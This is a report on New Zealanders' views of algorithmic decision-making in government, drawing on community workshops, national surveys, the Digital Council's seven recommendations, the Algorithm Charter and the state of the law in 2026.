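People wanted decisions with a major effect on someone's life to involve empathy, discretion and an understanding of culture. One ethnic community youth participant, discussing recruitment, thought algorithms could not have empathy, though some refined form of AI might one day take it into account. A participant in the Māori and Pacific youth workshop wanted "a human touch" in visa decisions and did not think a computer should judge whether somebody was a good person.

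Participants were uneasy even though officials already had the final say in most of the real government systems behind the scenarios, so putting a person at the end of the process was evidently not enough. Human oversight means a person can review, question or override what the algorithm produces. An official who has three minutes per case and must justify every departure from the score has little power to do so.

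Not everyone preferred a human. One of the Pacific youth leaders would trust an algorithm over a doctor if it used "real-time data", because people get stressed, tired and irrational, "and doctors are no exception". Yet the Pacific workshops were among those with very low trust in high-stakes government uses. The condition about real-time data may explain part of the difference, since another Pacific youth leader complained that the parole score was out of date. The two may also have disagreed.

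Many participants recognised that humans are biased too. Some pointed out that it would be wrong to compare algorithms with perfect human decision-makers, who do not exist. According to Pham, participants wanted someone to compare how efficient and effective algorithms and people were in practice. That comparison would be useful, but its result would depend on the measure used. For example, judging parole decisions by reconvictions would favour whichever method best predicted whom the police would catch.

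In the immigration scenario, one member of the public was pleased that somebody would review the decision, but worried about the stress of an appeal and asked what would happen to the algorithm afterwards. An appeal may correct the decision for one applicant while the system keeps making the same mistake with others, including people who lack the time, money or English to challenge it.

Participants wanted someone to oversee the organisations using algorithms, but they differed on who it should be. One, whom Pham quoted without naming the group, asked, "Who watches the watchers?" A woman with a migrant or refugee background, discussing recruitment, thought the government had to be involved to make sure the criteria were right. A member of the public discussing the same scenario thought reviews by trusted academics would be useful. In the youth support scenario, one participant wanted Māori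 to have equal decision-making power at every level of the ministries. A government regulator might reassure the woman discussing recruitment, but would do little to reassure someone who sees the government as the problem.

### How the views compare with national surveys

Four surveys give some idea of how widely New Zealanders share these concerns: KPMG's *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), conducted by the University of Melbourne; Kantar's survey on AI in the public sector (2025); Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026); and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *2026 annual survey on privacy* (2026).

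| Survey | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| KPMG | Willing to trust AI | 34% |
| KPMG | Current safeguards are sufficient | 23% |
| Kantar | Comfortable with government agencies using AI | 55% |
| Kantar | Strongly confident that government will use AI responsibly | 5% |
| Kantar | Want the option of dealing with a human | 66% |
| Ipsos | Comfortable with AI doing most of the work on online search results | 64% |
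| Ipsos | The same, for recommending medical treatment | 40% |
| Ipsos | The same, for screening job applicants | 34% |
| Office of the Privacy Commissioner | Concerned about agencies and businesses using AI and personal data to make decisions about people | 67% |

The surveys support the distinction participants drew between simple and serious decisions. Ipsos found that people were far more comfortable with AI for online searches than for choosing job applicants. Kantar found considerable scepticism about AI in justice and social services, and 46 per cent of its respondents wanted agencies to use AI only for low-risk or non-critical services. Wanting a human involved is also common well beyond the groups Toi Āria invited.

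Kantar's 55 per cent is harder to reconcile with the workshops, where many people had very low trust in government algorithms. But Kantar asked about AI in government generally, and the respondents who had dealt with it had mostly used chatbots. Someone can be happy to ask a chatbot about passport fees and still object to a parole score. Kantar's announcement also does not give the sample size, so the margin of error is unknown.

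The other survey questions also differ from the workshops. Ipsos asked about tasks "performed primarily by AI", while most of the government scenarios had an algorithm assisting an official. People might be more comfortable with AI screening job applicants if a manager also read every application. The Privacy Commissioner's question combined government with business and measured concern, which people can feel about an agency they broadly trust. All four surveys used the term AI, which many people now associate with chatbots, whereas ROC*ROI is a statistical formula from before 2005.

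Ipsos asked directly about bias in a survey of about 1,000 people, representative of New Zealanders under 75. Forty per cent trusted AI not to discriminate, and 44 per cent trusted people not to. Each figure has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the difference is too small to mean much. Like many workshop participants, New Zealanders seem to doubt both, so adding a human to an automated decision will not by itself convince them that it is fair.

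Some evidence also suggests that Māori views differ from those of the population as a whole. Kantar found that 36 per cent of Māori wanted agencies to follow Māori data sovereignty principles when handling iwi or hapū data, compared with 17 per cent of all respondents. Māori were also consistently more concerned about privacy in an earlier survey by the Privacy Commissioner, according to The Lawyer Mag's *Survey reveals Māori respondents consistently show higher concern about privacy*. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Privacy Survey 2026* (2026) included extra Māori respondents, 428 in all, so that their answers could be examined more closely. These results fit what Māori said in the workshops, but questions about privacy or data principles do not measure trust in the agency that makes the decision.

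## What did participants ask for, and what has the government done?

Participants wanted officials to start with people's problems and only then consider whether an algorithm could help, an approach that would stop some projects before anyone wrote code. One Whānau Ora navigator, discussing youth support, advised the government to "find an area that actually matters to family".

People also wanted to help design the systems, but they differed on how much say they should have. A blind or vision impaired participant asked officials to consult affected people about the criteria and to review the system afterwards. Whānau Ora navigators wanted iwi, hapū and whānau to help develop the system, and one wanted Māori and Pasifika "in the driver's seat". Controlling a project gives a community more power than being consulted, because the community can then change the project's purpose or cancel it,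 rather than give advice the agency can ignore.

Requests for openness covered four things:

- the wider system, including its purpose, who built it and how often it gets things wrong
- the data, including how an agency collected it and how long it keeps it
- the criteria and the weight each one carries
- the code.

Publishing code would not be enough for the blind or vision impaired participant who wanted an explanation that people could understand.

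Participants recognised that publishing exact criteria could let people "game the system". Inland Revenue uses algorithms to look for possible tax non-compliance, according to official papers released with *Aide memoire to the Minister of Statistics* (2020). A taxpayer who knew the exact triggers could stay just below them. The risk is much smaller for the parole score, because prisoners cannot change their age at first conviction. So an agency that keeps its criteria secret should have to show that people could manipulate the information it uses.

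Participants wanted agencies to tell them when an algorithm contributed to a decision, explain the result, and let them contest it, preferably with some face-to-face contact. They asked for clear rules and someone to enforce them. They also wanted agencies to seek consent actively, keep data secure, and continue testing and maintaining systems after launch.

### From requests to recommendations

The Digital Council for Aotearoa New Zealand turned these requests into seven recommendations, drawing on experts and officials as well.

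| Recommendation | Main reasons the council gave |
|---|---|
| 1. Fund community groups to lead their own data and ADM projects | Participants wanted processes that communities lead |
| 2. Fund a public sector team to test and apply best practice | Agencies were not fully applying existing frameworks |
| 3. Set up a public sector ADM hub | Government work lacked coordination, and the public had no single place to take concerns |
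| 4. Develop private sector rules or best practice | Participants wanted clear rules, and companies wanted certainty |
| 5. Build ADM systems from te ao Māori perspectives | Te Kotahi Research Institute proposed six actions |
| 6. Build a diverse digital workforce | Participants wanted people like them on design teams |
| 7. Improve public sector leaders' digital skills | The government's Digital Inclusion Blueprint had identified a gap in leaders' skills |

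The seventh recommendation draws least on the workshops. Participants wanted the people running these systems to have the right skills, but none of them asks for a leadership course in the published quotations. The fourth recommendation is weaker than what participants requested. The council thought uses of ADM varied too much for blanket regulation, so it proposed guidelines for companies, with formal rules only where a particular use needed them.

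### Community projects and a place to complain

Under the first recommendation, the government would pay for three to five projects, each lasting two or three years, and for their maintenance afterwards. Communities would choose the objectives and define success. They might collect data about their own aspirations, monitor the local environment or use ADM in planning. A whānau organisation could, for example, record how families fare after they come off a benefit, information that one navigator could not get from the benefits office.

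These projects would have given some people the control they asked for, on a small scale. But the council wanted to fund groups with established structures and relationships with government agencies, which would make a pilot more likely to succeed but also more likely to favour communities that officials already knew. The projects also wouldn't have changed the parole score or the surgical waiting list. The second recommendation came closer to that, since one government team would have reworked a high-stakes system with the people it affected and published its progress.

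The hub in the third recommendation would begin as a small team that tracked ADM across government. Anyone with a question, concern or complaint could go there first. A visa applicant who suspected an algorithm had counted against them would not need to work out which office ran it.

In its first phase, though, the hub would have had no power to make an agency change anything. The council listed monitoring and compliance only as functions to consider later. In 2019 the government had set up a purely advisory body, the Data Ethics Advisory Group, to which agencies could bring proposals. According to a May 2021 briefing released with *Aide memoire to the Minister of Statistics*, an external review concluded that the group needed a new focus because relatively few agencies sought or followed its advice. A hub without powers might have had the same trouble, although complaints would still have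 shown officials where people were having problems.

### Te Kotahi's six actions

The fifth recommendation came almost entirely from the Māori experts' wānanga. West and colleagues proposed that the government should:

- build data and digital capacity in Māori communities and among Māori practitioners
- develop robust ways to assess whether algorithms are equitable
- give Māori a meaningful part in agencies' assessments of their own algorithms
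- support partnership in governing, developing and using algorithms
- create a Māori values framework and guidelines based on tikanga (customary practices)
- explore uses of ADM that involve te reo Māori, tikanga and mātauranga Māori (Māori knowledge).

West and colleagues use nzRISK to show why equity needs its own assessment. This model estimates a patient's chance of dying after surgery, using the records of more than 360,000 patients. Being Māori raises the estimate about as much as being nearly ten years older does for a patient of European or Asian descent. In their hypothetical example, a hospital uses the model to fast-track low-risk patients and shorten its waiting list. Even if every estimate were accurate, Māori patients, who already had poorer access to specialists, would tend to wait longer. A test of accuracy would not detect this, but an equity assessment could, by comparing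 waiting times before the hospital adopted the policy.

The council endorsed all six actions, but these did not include the strong Māori regulatory body that experts at the wānanga had also called for. Someone at the wānanga pointed out that building capacity is slow, and the experts considered action urgent because these systems were already affecting Māori.

### The charter that already existed

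In July 2020, about two months before the workshops, the government launched the Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand. Agencies that sign it make commitments on transparency, partnership with Māori, people, data, privacy and human rights, and human oversight. They promise clear communication and a way to appeal. The government had therefore already formally agreed to much of what participants would ask for.

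The council thought the charter covered many of the right areas, but it was voluntary and nobody monitored whether signatories followed it. Agencies rate the risk of their own algorithms by the likelihood and severity of harm, and must apply the charter when both are high. West and colleagues point out that this leaves much to an agency's judgement, and that an agency apparently faces no external accountability if it fails to apply the charter.

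As an example of self-assessment going wrong, they cite a privacy check on a facial recognition system. The Department of Internal Affairs rated the project medium risk, even though its own assessment recorded highly sensitive information and several high and medium risks. The Ministry of Justice used the charter's method to assess its three algorithms, which help collect fines and other debts, and rated them all low risk. Those ratings may well be right, but the ministry assigned them itself.

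Māori critics had also objected to the draft. Te Mana Raraunga wanted regulation with accountability and redress, and Māori governance of data at every level. Karaitiana Taiuru, who has written Māori ethics guidelines for AI, complained that the draft used the phrase "te ao Māori" without substance. The final charter added a reference to the principles of the Treaty but excluded Māori data sovereignty, on the grounds that it was complex and needed separate consideration. West and colleagues reject this reasoning. They argue that because models learn from data, the government has to address who controls the data before anyone builds the algorithm.

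By September 2021, 26 agencies had signed, including those responsible for the parole, visa and youth support systems in the workshop scenarios. The Ministry of Health had also signed, but the district health boards, which used the waiting list tool, were not listed as signatories.

Among the signatories, Police set up an independent expert panel to review algorithms, and Immigration New Zealand set up a review board for data science. Stats NZ, the national statistics agency, reported considerable progress on algorithmic transparency in its *Open Government Partnership New Zealand National Action Plan 2018-2021*. But in the May 2021 briefing, it told the minister that some agencies had struggled to work out what the charter required in practice. Stats NZ arranged an independent review of how agencies were applying the charter, but the review did not focus on the charter's content, which left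 little room for the Māori critics' main objections.

### Support in principle

David Clark, then Minister for the Digital Economy and Communications, welcomed the council's report at the University of Otago in April 2021. Clark said the government supported all seven recommendations in principle, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Govt urged to keep algorithms in check*. Clark argued, partly on commercial grounds, that digital exports could give New Zealand an advantage, but only if people trusted how the country used and shared data. Participants had been more concerned about what happened to patients, prisoners and visa applicants.

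The government's support in principle did not commit it to a budget or timetable. The council had asked for a plan to monitor progress and a small team to coordinate the work, and warned that trying to do it "on a shoestring is a recipe for failure".

Officials cited the report in their May 2021 briefing, alongside a study of facial recognition, as evidence of the need to foster trust. By September, Clark had asked for advice on a body like Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which had about 50 staff. Officials listed what such a body might do in New Zealand, including advising on best practice, bringing te ao Māori perspectives into data management and engaging with the public. These functions resembled those of the council's hub in some ways but did not include handling individual complaints.

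The council had also wanted its recommendations to form part of a national digital strategy. According to Inside Government's *Digital Council to be shut down*, the government launched one in 2022, and the council helped shape two of its themes, trust and inclusion. Clark then decided that this was "an appropriate time to disestablish the council", which met for the last time on 15 December 2022. A board of four government chief executives, with one independent adviser, took over coordination. Clark also expected to open a data ethics centre in the new year.

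The council had told Clark it was not the kind of group that "walks away from our work once it is published". The council lasted about 20 months after publication. Its website closed in August 2023, according to the Department of Internal Affairs' *Digital Council website*, which links to an archived copy.

In October 2024, Brown and Pendergrast concluded that the recommendations were "not directly implemented as suggested". They acknowledged that some initiatives addressed similar themes, but thought many of the issues persisted. Both were on the research team, so they had no obvious reason to play down the research's influence. However, their judgement is general, because their slides do not go through the recommendations one by one.

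They also described how public engagement can fail. Ministers and officials may change. Faafoi and Shaw launched the council, but Clark held both the digital and statistics portfolios by the time its report was ready. People may also give their time and see no improvement, or tire of researchers who keep returning to them. This was a particular risk here because many of the communities had seen few results from earlier consultations, so a project about trust could reduce their trust.

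Brown and Pendergrast did find some value in the work. The British centre and other research groups abroad took an interest, and the researchers considered the project an example of good participatory practice. That may improve later consultations, but it does little for people whose parole hearings still use the same score.

### The rules in 2026

The Law Commission (2026) said in April that New Zealand still had no overarching law, standards or guidance on how agencies should use ADM lawfully and consistently. Its president, Mark Hickford, described a "siloed approach" to legal risk, similar to the lack of coordination the council reported in 2020. The Minister of Justice has asked the commission to review the law, and the commission lists the review as in progress. The review covers systems ranging from simple if-then rules to AI agents that carry out a series of actions with limited supervision.

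In the meantime, agencies have the charter, separate guidance on generative AI, and general laws that mostly predate both.

| Participants' request | What applied in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Start from community needs | Voluntary charter commitments |
| Involve affected people or give them control | Voluntary charter commitments, but no overarching ADM law that shares control |
| Be open about the system, data, criteria and code | Voluntary charter commitments, plus a right to request agencies' internal decision-making rules |
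| Explain decisions and allow challenges | A right to request reasons, complaints to the Ombudsman, and judicial review |
| Enforce rules | Privacy Commissioner's compliance notices for personal information, but no overarching ADM law to enforce |
| Maintain systems | No overarching ADM standard |

Of the things participants asked for, explanations and ways to challenge decisions have the strongest legal support. The Official Information Act 1982 lets people ask for the reasons behind a decision about them and for the rules an agency used. But this is a poor substitute for being told, because people have to suspect that an algorithm was involved before they think to ask about it, and several participants were surprised that agencies used algorithms at all.

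In *Yorston v Attorney General*, a 2026 case about errors in an automated report of someone's convictions, the Court of Appeal also rejected an argument that automation put the errors beyond judicial review. *Automation under review* (2026), by the law firm Simpson Grierson, treats the ruling as a warning about AI-driven decisions too. But the case was about retrieving records, so the courts have yet to settle how closely they will examine a predictive score. Going to court is also demanding for people who, like one workshop participant, already worried about the stress of an appeal.

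Some statutes explicitly let agencies make decisions through "automated electronic systems". Legal researchers quoted in Scoop's *Legislation Should Not Be Code, But Law As Code Is The Future* wanted Parliament to give more guidance on judging whether such a system is reasonably reliable. In 2020, the Māori experts had similarly discussed whether it was enough for an agency's chief executive to be convinced that a system was reliable.

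Canada has kept its rules more up to date. It completed four reviews of its directive on automated decision-making while New Zealand's charter changed little, according to *The Algorithm Charter has yet to develop into the world-class framework*. Two of those reviews followed the release of ChatGPT. New Zealand officials have to reconcile the charter with newer guidance on generative AI that largely overlaps with it.

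The government has made the least progress on participants' request for control. The Human Rights Commission's *AI and Digital Technologies* was still calling for Māori to have, at a minimum, meaningful influence over how systems are governed and used. The Law Commission's review could lead to firmer rights to explanations and fair treatment. Hickford said a clear framework would keep decisions "lawful, transparent and fair" and give agencies more confidence to invest in automation, but did not mention letting communities lead.
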